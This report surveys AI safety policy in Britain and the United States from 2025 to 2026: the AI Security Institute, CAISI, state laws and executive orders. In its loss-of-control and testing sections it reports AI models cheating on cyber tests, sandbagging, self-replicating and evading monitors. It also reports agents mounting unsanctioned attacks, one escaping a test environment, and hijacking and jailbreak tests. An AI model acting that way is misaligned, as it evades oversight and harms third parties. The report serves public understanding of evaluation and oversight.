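Crime was the main addition Kyle had announced. To find out how readily models would help criminals, researchers wrote requests for technical advice, such as how to embezzle from a company without its auditors noticing. Some requests were plainly harmful, while others could have had an innocent purpose. The researchers reworded the requests to produce many variations, put them to a range of models, and had another model grade each reply as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. These early tests used only text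 and single exchanges, and they measured whether a model would comply rather than how much its answer would help a real criminal. The institute planned to compare people using AI with people using only internet search.

The institute's work on cyberattacks grew as models improved. By May 2025 it had more than 80 automated cyber tests and was planning "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model must carry out an attack step by step. The institute reported testing seven language models on two such ranges in 2026. That spring it found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was significantly better at multi-step attacks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the simulated attacks from start to finish. On a narrower set of cyber tasks, the length of task that models could complete alone had been doubling every few months, and the doubling time had shortened. In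 July, however, the institute reported finding models cheating in all of its cyber capability tests.

### Loss of control and alignment

The institute also continued to address loss of control. Less than a month after Kyle's speech, it wrote in *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* that developers might lose control of "highly intelligent AI systems" and that the gap between capabilities and mitigations was growing fast. In its research agenda, the institute then gave the subject its own team, Autonomous Systems, which investigates whether models could get round the measures developers use to control them, and whether they tend to try.

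To test whether a model could copy itself across the internet, the team divided the problem into smaller skills and wrote 50 tasks to measure them. In one task, a model has to copy another model's weights while doing a legitimate job, without a third model noticing. The team was also worried about "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test so that people underestimate it. A model might misbehave so rarely that a short test misses it, wait to misbehave until a date when testing would normally be over, or recognise that it is being tested. The last possibility threatens all the institute's other work, because a model could hide skills relevant to biological weapons as easily as the ability to copy itself.

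Models' success rate on the AI Security Institute's self-replication tests rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Models could sometimes sandbag, or deliberately underperform, when researchers told them to. By the end of 2025, the institute had found no evidence of models spontaneously trying to sandbag or replicate themselves.

In 2026, during one of the institute's routine cyber evaluations, AI agents acted against real people and organisations without permission. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, pursued a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people rely on. The institute disclosed the incident, and on 1 October it described how it had made its tests more secure and said that some of this work was unfinished.

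Later that month the AI Security Institute published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examined why the model had pursued the attack and what others could learn from it about overseeing AI. While trying to measure what a hacker could do with the model, the institute had obtained evidence about what the model would do without permission. In September it had also found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

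The institute also paid other researchers to work on alignment, which means making AI systems reliably act as people intend. It launched the Alignment Project in 2025 with other funders, including the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic. The first round gave over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of between £50,000 and £1 million, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. This total includes money from all the funders, so it does not show how much the British government spent on alignment. The project aimed to find ways to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions, and to design systems that would not attempt them.

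According to the UK government, the institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, called alignment one of the "most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time" at the launch. The government also described alignment as a way to remove a barrier to AI adoption. So it still funded research on loss of control while using the language of growth, and that language may have helped to justify the funding.

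The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* told applicants to expect a new round of this funding in the summer of 2026. The project's website later said that a similar programme was unlikely that year, although the institute expected to offer other academic grants.

In the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), the institute's leaders warned Burnham, who had taken office in July 2026, about loss of control of AI. Burnham read passages from the letter to a parliamentary committee on 30 November, and Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The institute was "highly uncertain" but thought AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global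 action* (2026), the institute also told Burnham there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

### Social harms without bias

Of the two programmes on social harms in the May 2025 agenda, Societal Resilience was new that year. Its researchers study what happens when people and businesses use AI widely. They chose four priorities, according to the AI Security Institute's *Navigating the uncharted*:

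- Dependence on AI for critical decisions, such as running energy grids, where errors could cause widespread failures.
- Emotional dependence on chatbots and AI companions, especially among young people.
- Fraud and other crime.
- Instability in financial markets as AI agents make more connected decisions.

The other programme, Human Influence, studies whether AI can persuade, deceive or manipulate people, mainly through experiments with volunteers. In one experiment, people and chatbots play a game in which a "detective" tries to work out from an online conversation whether another player is lying. Researchers can use such games to measure deception without exposing anyone to real fraud.

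The exclusion of "freedom of speech" did not end research on political information. The AI Security Institute says it published a study in September 2025 on whether chatbots inform or misinform voters, and that in December the journal *Science* published its research on how AI models persuade people. The institute's later posts cover chatbot flattery, the productivity of workers who use AI, and whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked. Meyer was therefore wrong that the institute had stopped watching societal risks as a whole.

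Bias is not one of the four priorities of the Societal Resilience team, and discrimination does not appear in the agenda's longer list of large-scale risks, which includes threats to jobs and unreliable outputs that endanger health. The team plans to study which groups are most vulnerable, and is interested in how healthcare and the courts use AI. It has no programme to look for discrimination, though its researchers could come across it in this work.

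Kyle wrote to Onwurah that his department was dealing with bias in other ways, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which backs new methods of reducing discrimination by AI, and through its work on AI assurance. Assurance means checking that an AI system does what its makers claim, and in Britain private firms do much of it. Kyle did not mention any staff, budget or access to unreleased models for either programme. The government's 2025 plan for the assurance industry included an £11 million innovation fund, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), but that fund is for assurance technology in general and is much smaller than the institute's annual budget. Neither programme gave another public body a capacity to test frontier models for bias comparable to the institute's.

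The renaming did not change discrimination law, and employers and public services that use AI must still comply with the Equality Act 2010. But the government gave up its plan to have a well-funded public laboratory look for bias in the most capable models before others build products on them. The institute had published little on bias, so the renaming narrowed its mandate more than it reduced its output.

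Ministers also continued to act on other social harms. In an October 2026 speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) put protection from "new social harms" first among the government's responsibilities. His examples were a ban on using AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent, and a planned ban on social media for children under 16. Neither ban deals with biased decisions about jobs, loans or public services.

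### Staff, money and access to models

The institute grew considerably through its change of name. It had 23 technical researchers in February 2024 and more than 30 that May. By late 2026 it had over 100 technical staff, according to the AI Security Institute's *About*, and a budget of £66 million a year. The Taskforce's initial £100 million was not an annual sum, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The institute also had priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion.

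The AI Security Institute began under the science department but is now part of the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. In its November 2026 budget, Burnham's government promised another £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defences that use AI, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The government did not say how much of this the institute would receive.

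The institute's access to models is less certain than its staff or money, because it cannot compel a company to share a model. In its first year it evaluated 16 models, and the companies that worked with it included OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It continued to test models before release after the renaming, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through these tests.

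In September 2026 the White House asked leading American developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews, according to a *Politico* report that Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite. For the 17 days before access resumed, the institute kept its name, mandate, staff and budget, but had no early access to the newest models and no legal means of regaining it. On 12 October the British government confirmed that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, following work with the developers and the American government.

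### The promised law

Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised to introduce binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models. More than two years after Labour took office, Britain still has no such law. In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the country "does not have a legislative framework for frontier AI safety and governance".

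The committee praised the institute but thought that voluntary cooperation was too weak a foundation for its work. Companies do not have to give it new models before release, and if it considers a model dangerous and the developer disagrees, no one has to act on its view. The committee identified ten gaps in British policy. For example, the government has no statutory power to obtain models or to restrict or halt their deployment, and developers do not have to provide evidence of safety before release or report serious incidents. The committee also wanted the government to define which harms and levels of risk are unacceptable, a question that the Seoul signatories had largely left to companies.

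One proposal is to give developers a statutory duty to prevent harm. The committee argued that Britain would also need targeted rules, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international agreement. Another difficulty is that most leading developers are American or Chinese companies, outside British jurisdiction. A British law could set conditions for selling a model in Britain, but it could not easily stop a company from training one abroad or recall a model whose weights anyone can download.

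The government had begun to consider legislation a month earlier. Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and told companies not to release systems whose risks they could not adequately control. Alongside the speech, the government said in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that it would explore strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and the wider rules for essential services to deal with AI systems that evade human oversight. It would also look at how to identify and report near misses.

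This would be a notable extension of scope, because British policy has so far treated loss of control as a subject for research and not for legal duties. However, the bill's main purpose is to protect services such as hospitals, energy and water from cyberattacks. It also covers data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT, and requires operators to report serious attacks within 24 hours. A hospital might have to prepare for an AI agent escaping control, even though the agent's developer would not have to show the model to anyone.

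On 30 November, Burnham proposed four principles for an international agreement during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20. They were that people should be able to control AI and intervene when it goes wrong, that developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and that AI should benefit the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. He suggested that the experts might work inside the companies' laboratories. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee that had listed the ten gaps, asked whether companies would accept this, since Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence. Burnham replied that some people in the industry were asking for intervention.

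The Prime Minister's Office described the proposed agreement as a compact on "AI safety", although the institute that would help write its technical standards still has "security" in its name. The principles respond to several of the committee's criticisms, but they are a negotiating position. The only British legislation the government said it would pass was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with an amendment requiring a review of whether the new rules should cover government services. The government asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. In early December 2026, a developer could still decline that offer without breaking any British law on frontier AI.

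## The United States in 2025: a repealed order and a renamed institute

Britain had no binding rule on frontier models to repeal, but the United States had the beginnings of one in President Biden's 2023 executive order. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Within six months his administration had also renamed the US AI Safety Institute and published a national plan for AI. Revoking the order removed a legal duty on developers, while the renamed institute had a narrower mandate but kept most of its testing.

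### The revocation of Biden's order

On 20 January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's AI order and dozens of orders on other subjects in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Its opening section attacks diversity programmes and border policy but gives no reason for ending the AI order.

Trump gave his reasons three days later in Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). He made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and called for AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The order never uses the word "risk", and it uses "safe" only when citing the title of Biden's order.

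Trump told three White House officials to review everything that agencies had done under Biden and identify any actions that might obstruct the new policy. Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions. Trump also gave his staff 60 days to revise the rules on how federal agencies use and buy AI, and 180 days to write an action plan.

The reporting duty on developers was the main legal protection that ended, though the government had barely begun to use it. In January 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent selected AI companies a single survey. To collect such information regularly, BIS (2024) proposed a rule that September. Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, explained how it would work:

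- A company planning a sufficiently large training run in the next six months would tell BIS every quarter. Companies planning large computing clusters would do the same.
- BIS would send the company questions, which it would have to answer within 30 days. It would have seven days to answer any follow-up questions.
- BIS would always ask about red-teaming and model weights, as Biden had ordered, but could ask about other subjects too.
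- A company that did not comply could face civil or criminal penalties.

Some Republican politicians and a libertarian group, the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, objected to Biden's use of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to collect information from AI companies in peacetime. Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, thought this a reasonable policy objection but a weak legal one, because the act defines national defence very broadly. The companies did not oppose regular reporting in principle. Anthropic asked to report twice a year instead of quarterly, and OpenAI wanted limits on what BIS could ask and how it could use the answers.

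BIS had not finalized the rule when Biden left office, so companies never had to send quarterly reports. But the revocation ended the instruction to collect them, and with it the only federal requirement for developers to disclose tests for dangerous capabilities, including the ability to evade human control, leaving the government to rely on voluntary disclosure.

### New instructions for outside researchers

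The US AI Safety Institute survived the revocation, but its future was uncertain. In February 2025, Fortune (2025) reported fears of heavy layoffs there. The article noted that cuts would seem inconsistent with the views of Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, who had praised NIST and its AI work at his confirmation hearing.

In March the institute's parent agency, NIST, changed its agreement with the outside scientists working with the institute. According to EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a reprint of a *Wired* article, NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of these scientists and asked them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias". It also dropped from the agreement the development of tools for labelling AI-generated content and tracing where content came from.

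Fairness and ideological bias are different problems. Fairness researchers study, for example, whether a hiring program rejects qualified women more often than qualified men. The administration used "ideological bias" to mean the political slant of a model's answers. NIST kept the word "bias" in its new wording but dropped the explicit aims of addressing discrimination and deepfakes.

The new agreement applied to outside partners and did not specify which models the institute's own staff should test or what they should test for. Its effect on research is hard to judge because NIST had published almost nothing about what these partners did.

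### From the US AI Safety Institute to CAISI

On 3 June 2025 Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and remain part of NIST. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. But the institute's guidance and tests had always been voluntary.

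The department gave CAISI three main groups of risks to assess:

- Capabilities that could threaten national security. The centre was to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".
- Security weaknesses in adversaries' AI systems, including backdoors (hidden ways to get in or trigger bad behaviour) and "other covert, malicious behavior".
- Foreign influence on people who use those systems.

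CAISI's mandate still included misuse, the largest part of the institute's earlier work on catastrophic risk, but not discrimination or privacy, on which the institute had been due to prepare guidance for regulators.

Lutnick did not name loss of control, and neither had the institute's founding announcements. He mentioned covert behaviour by AI systems only in connection with foreign adversaries. The words "such as" would still allow CAISI to test whether an American model deceives its developers, if officials considered this a national security risk. The emphasis on "demonstrable" risks makes such tests less likely, because loss of control is hard to demonstrate before it happens.

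CAISI would also assess the state of international competition in AI and represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, tasks that have little to do with preventing harm. Its agreements with developers would remain voluntary.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, which MacKenzie wrote for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, presented the announcement as a continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece listed by the Harvard Kennedy School, thought the new name marked a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competitiveness. The mandate supports MacKenzie's view on weapons and cyberattacks, but Carvao was right about social harms and the centre's new role in promoting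 American industry.

### The AI Action Plan

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. Most of it concerns faster innovation, new data centres and power supplies, and the export of American technology, but it covers technical safety problems more fully than either Trump's January order or Lutnick's statement.

America's AI Action Plan acknowledged that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. This makes the model's behaviour hard to predict, a serious obstacle to using it in defence or wherever lives are at stake. The plan recommended a research programme led by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. The programme would cover interpretability (the study of how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour), methods of controlling AI systems, and robustness against attack.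 The plan also proposed an event where academics would look for weaknesses in AI systems.

Researchers who study loss of control also work on some of these problems. The plan justifies the research mainly by the need for reliable systems and does not discuss models escaping human control, but better control methods would help with both.

Under the plan, agencies are to develop evaluation guidelines, build places to test AI systems and improve the science of measuring them. CAISI is in charge of working with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. The listed risks include cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, a longer list than Lutnick's. The plan also recommends that federally funded research institutions buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers.

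The plan also covers accidents. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a presentation by two NIST employees, quotes the plan's call for preparations so that "if systems fail, the impacts to critical services or infrastructure are minimized". Such failures can happen without a hostile actor, so the plan is not limited to security in the narrow sense.

The largest cut is to language on social harms. The plan directs the Commerce Department to revise NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, and remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. It does not call for removing harmful bias or privacy, which the framework also covers. The plan also recommends that the government buy language models only from developers whose systems are objective and free from "ideological bias".

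The plan also directs CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points or censor their answers, according to a passage quoted by Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China. Officials thus wanted to remove misinformation from general guidance for American organisations while treating propaganda in Chinese models as a national security problem.

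These recommendations directed the work of federal agencies and placed no duty on private developers. The agencies would still need staff and money to carry them out.

### Testing agreements and Chinese models

The US AI Safety Institute's first two testing agreements, signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, survived its renaming as CAISI. In May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and a spokesperson said the older two were "ongoing", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). CAISI had renegotiated the older agreements to reflect Lutnick's directions and the Action Plan, and said it would conduct pre-deployment evaluations.

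The number of companies with announced agreements had risen from two to five under an administration that disliked the word "safety". Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that later in May the Commerce Department removed the description of the three new agreements from its website without explanation. Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer that the centre's testing of frontier models continued.

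CAISI also continued to work on chemical risks. In February 2025, soon after Trump's order, the US AI Safety Institute had begun a research partnership with Scale AI. The partnership produced its first benchmark, or standardised test, in October 2026 (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). CAISI became CAISSI in the autumn of 2026, when the administration replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

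The benchmark, DualChem, has 600 questions on subjects such as how to design and make molecules. Earlier tests had mostly used openly harmful requests, but the answers to these questions have both innocent and dangerous uses. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67 per cent. Even when a model recognised that a question might have a dangerous use, it usually answered, and models did not refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low. Scale's head of policy said that the government had chosen chemistry as the subject.

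Most of CAISI's published evaluations of individual models concern Chinese ones. The first, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, appeared in September 2025. The centre compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks. It tested their security in two ways:

- To measure hijacking, researchers gave AI agents hidden instructions meant to divert them from their users' tasks. In a simulated environment, agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model followed such instructions 12 times as often as American frontier models did. Some sent phishing emails or stole login details.
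- To measure jailbreaking, they used a common trick for getting round a model's refusals. DeepSeek's most secure model then complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The evaluation also measured commercial performance, such as cost and downloads, and Lutnick used the results to declare that "American AI dominates". The comparison was useful to companies choosing a model, but it also served the administration's trade policy. Performing much better than DeepSeek does not establish that the American models are safe.

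CAISI continued to evaluate Chinese models as they improved. In November 2025 it judged Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking to be the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1. DeepSeek V4 Pro took its place in 2026. CAISI reported that V4 Pro scored 32 per cent on one set of cyber tasks, compared with 71 per cent for GPT-5.5, but came close on one mathematics test, with 97 per cent to GPT-5.5's 100. The V4 evaluation covered cyberattacks, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, but not censorship.

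Khanna complained about this omission in a letter to Lutnick in August 2026. Citing press reports, he wrote that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in its latest evaluations of Chinese models, although the Action Plan had called for such findings.

### The consortium's new name

On 29 May 2026, NIST also changed the name of the AI Safety Institute Consortium to the NIST AI Consortium. Companies, universities and other organisations had advised the institute through the consortium. NIST said it would continue some of its earlier work but concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption, including the use of American AI technology.

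NIST planned six task groups for the consortium, and their work was more mixed than this description suggests. Three would work on draft testing standards, evaluation methods, and templates for documenting models and data. A fourth would help build tools for assessing AI's risks and effects. A fifth would look for ways to reduce misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, and faulty reasoning in language models used for intelligence analysis. For the sixth, NIST was restarting the old consortium's group on chemical and biological security.

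The consortium regained a working group on misuse when "safety" was removed from its name. The programme also still covered misinformation and bias, but mainly as problems for intelligence analysts.

It is unclear how much the old consortium achieved. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* pointed out that NIST had not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. The article traced both the renaming and the change of scope to a recommendation in the Action Plan.

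### Limits on publication

On 9 June 2026 *The Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implemented Executive Order 14409, Trump's 2 June order on testing advanced models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the article.

Members of both parties took the report seriously. On 30 June, Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials, asking them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He supported a larger role for the National Security Agency, but argued that open findings help researchers and warn businesses about unsafe Chinese models. Like Khanna, he cited press reports rather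 than a written order.

The halt was not complete, whatever officials ordered. CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, a week after the *Journal*'s report. On 23 July, CAISI and the British AI Security Institute published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, Moonshot's next major model.

The two institutes tested Kimi K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks. One exercise was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the most capable American models averaged step 28.5. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result applies only to small, poorly protected systems. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

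The Associated Press's report in November that the centre had "stopped publishing its research" (ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026)) was too broad. The centre's list of publications at NIST includes an assessment of GLM-5.3, released in August, practices for dealing with incidents during training and evaluation, and draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people with a task. However, the evaluations of individual models on the list since June 2025 are all of Chinese models, so the public still learned little from the centre about the dangerous capabilities of new American ones.

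### Money, leadership and influence

CAISI had far less money than its British counterpart. Transformer put CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, with $10 million from Congress and the rest from half of a two-year loan. It wrote that the British institute had almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. The Associated Press counted only the $10 million, which made CAISI's funding one-eighth of the British institute's.

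The centre also lost two directors in 2026. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and NIST's director took over temporarily. Some technical staff remained. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, was still CAISI's "head of AI safety" in July, according to Transformer.

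No company or federal agency had to follow CAISI's advice. Transformer described CAISI as only peripherally involved when the administration restricted exports of two Anthropic models, although CAISI staff appear to have tested one of them a few days earlier. The documents that Anthropic and OpenAI published with their new models listed several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI's testing may have been poorer, or the centre may have reported problems privately.

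Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff were asked in the autumn to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that politicians might alter or suppress findings about cybersecurity or biological weapons. Others hoped that the arrangement would bring the centre more attention and money.

In June 2026 the House science committee approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, to write CAISI into law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. The bill would authorise $20 million a year and require a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST. The bill would make CAISI harder to abolish, but would not require developers to submit models.

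### California and New York

While the federal government relied on voluntary agreements, two states passed binding laws on frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold that Biden had used.

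California defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute in one of three ways:

- It gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
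- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The last of these is loss of control, which Lutnick had left out of CAISI's mandate. The law also requires developers to report certain incidents to the state within 15 days, including some in which a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring. If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert the authorities within 24 hours.

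Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. California thus gave legal force to promises similar to those companies had made at Seoul, but it does not require developers to get permission before releasing a model.

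Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. Amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's law, including in its definition of catastrophic risk. The act gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office to oversee developers. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

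| Text | Misuse | Loss of control | Social harms | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, 2023 | Weapons and cyberattacks | Named | Discrimination, privacy, disinformation | Reporting duty, revoked in January 2025 |
| Lutnick's statement, 2025 | Cyber, biological and chemical risks | Not named | Foreign influence only | Voluntary agreements |
| AI Action Plan, 2025 | Weapons and cyberattacks | Research on control, but risk not named | Misinformation and diversity to be cut from guidance | Instructions and recommendations to agencies |
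| California's law | Weapons and cyberattacks | Named | Not covered | Binding, with penalties |
| New York's law | Weapons and cyberattacks | Named | Not covered | Binding from January 2027, with penalties |

### The order against state laws

Trump tried to clear away state AI laws with Executive Order 14365, which he signed on 11 December 2025, about a week before Hochul signed New York's. He argued that 50 different sets of rules would burden companies and that the country needed a single, light national standard. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so he used other methods:

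- The attorney general was to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, for example on the ground that they interfere with trade between states.
- The commerce secretary was to list the laws that the administration considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal money for broadband.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws.
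- The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when federal law on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require AI models to change truthful answers.
- White House officials were to draft a law for Congress that would override conflicting state rules.

The order's main example of a bad law was Colorado's, which deals with discrimination by AI systems, not catastrophic risk. But a national disclosure standard could also displace the reporting duties in California and New York. Trump said the proposed federal law should leave some state rules alone, such as those protecting children, but he made no exception for rules on catastrophic risk.

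Congress had already shown little support for such a law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a budget bill's ban on enforcing state AI laws. A year later a draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan again included a clause overriding state rules. Most Democrats found the clause too broad, and Transformer reported that this had "all but killed" the draft's chances in that Congress.

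## The June 2026 American order on testing models before release

On 2 June 2026, six months after ordering his officials to challenge state AI laws, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a voluntary federal procedure for testing advanced models before their release. Developers can give the government early access to models that are exceptionally good at hacking. The order covers no other dangerous capability. The National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency that also protects secret government networks, decides which models qualify.

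### How the order works

Most of the order's official text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns defending computer networks. Trump gave agencies 30 days to strengthen the protection of military and civilian systems. He also told them to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including advanced AI models where appropriate. The Treasury was to set up a clearinghouse where the government and companies could coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes.

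Section 3 deals with frontier models. Officials had 60 days to set up a procedure with four steps:

1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on meets that definition. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
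3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose these partners, who use their early access to protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners receive the model, which may be some time before the public does. The period is also a maximum, so a developer could offer the government a week and still follow the procedure.

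Section 3 also states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so officials cannot use it to build a licensing system. They keep any powers they have under other laws, which another part of the order preserves. The order sets no penalty for developers that do not take part, and it gives the government no new power to block a model that its testers find dangerous.

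### A hacking model and a pathogen model

Suppose a company is about to release two models. The first can find unknown flaws in software and break into well-defended networks, but is weak in biology. The second can guide a non-expert through making a dangerous pathogen, but is poor at hacking.

The first model would score highly on the classified benchmark, and the NSA director could designate it a covered frontier model. The company could then let government experts examine it for up to 30 days and help choose the hospitals or power companies that would use it first. The second model would score badly and fall outside the order, no matter how dangerous its biological advice was. Its developer could still submit it to CAISI, whose mandate includes biosecurity, under a separate voluntary arrangement.

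Frontier models are general-purpose, so one that can help make a pathogen may well be good at hacking too. If the NSA director designated such a model for its hacking ability, government scientists might use their access to test its knowledge of biology. The order does not rule this out, although it makes access subject to agreed limits on use. The order leaves a bigger gap for specialised models, because a model trained mainly on DNA sequences might never come near a threshold for hacking.

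### Models that act against their developers' wishes

The order has no provision on loss of control. Its benchmark measures how well a model can hack, so two equally skilled models would get the same score even if only one of them would hack without permission. The score is still relevant to loss of control, because a model that is better at hacking could do more damage if it escaped, but the score does not help predict an escape.

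In a section on criminals, Trump told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting "anyone who utilizes AI" to break into computers, including by "employing AI agents". This covers a person who sends an agent to steal data, but it is harder to apply when an agent breaks into a company's systems without being told to, because American computer-crime law generally requires a person to have acted knowingly or intentionally.

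In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then said that its models had broken into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported that the government finalized its own tests days later and that they would measure models' hacking capabilities. The official who announced the tests did not indicate that they would also measure whether a model attacks without permission.

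Trump came closer to the subject in a separate national security memorandum dated 5 June. It requires the AI systems that military and intelligence agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. The requirement does not cover systems that developers release to everyone else.

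### The abandoned signing in May

The administration began to reconsider its approach after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability. Anthropic called the model too dangerous for public release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5-Cyber added to the concern in Washington.

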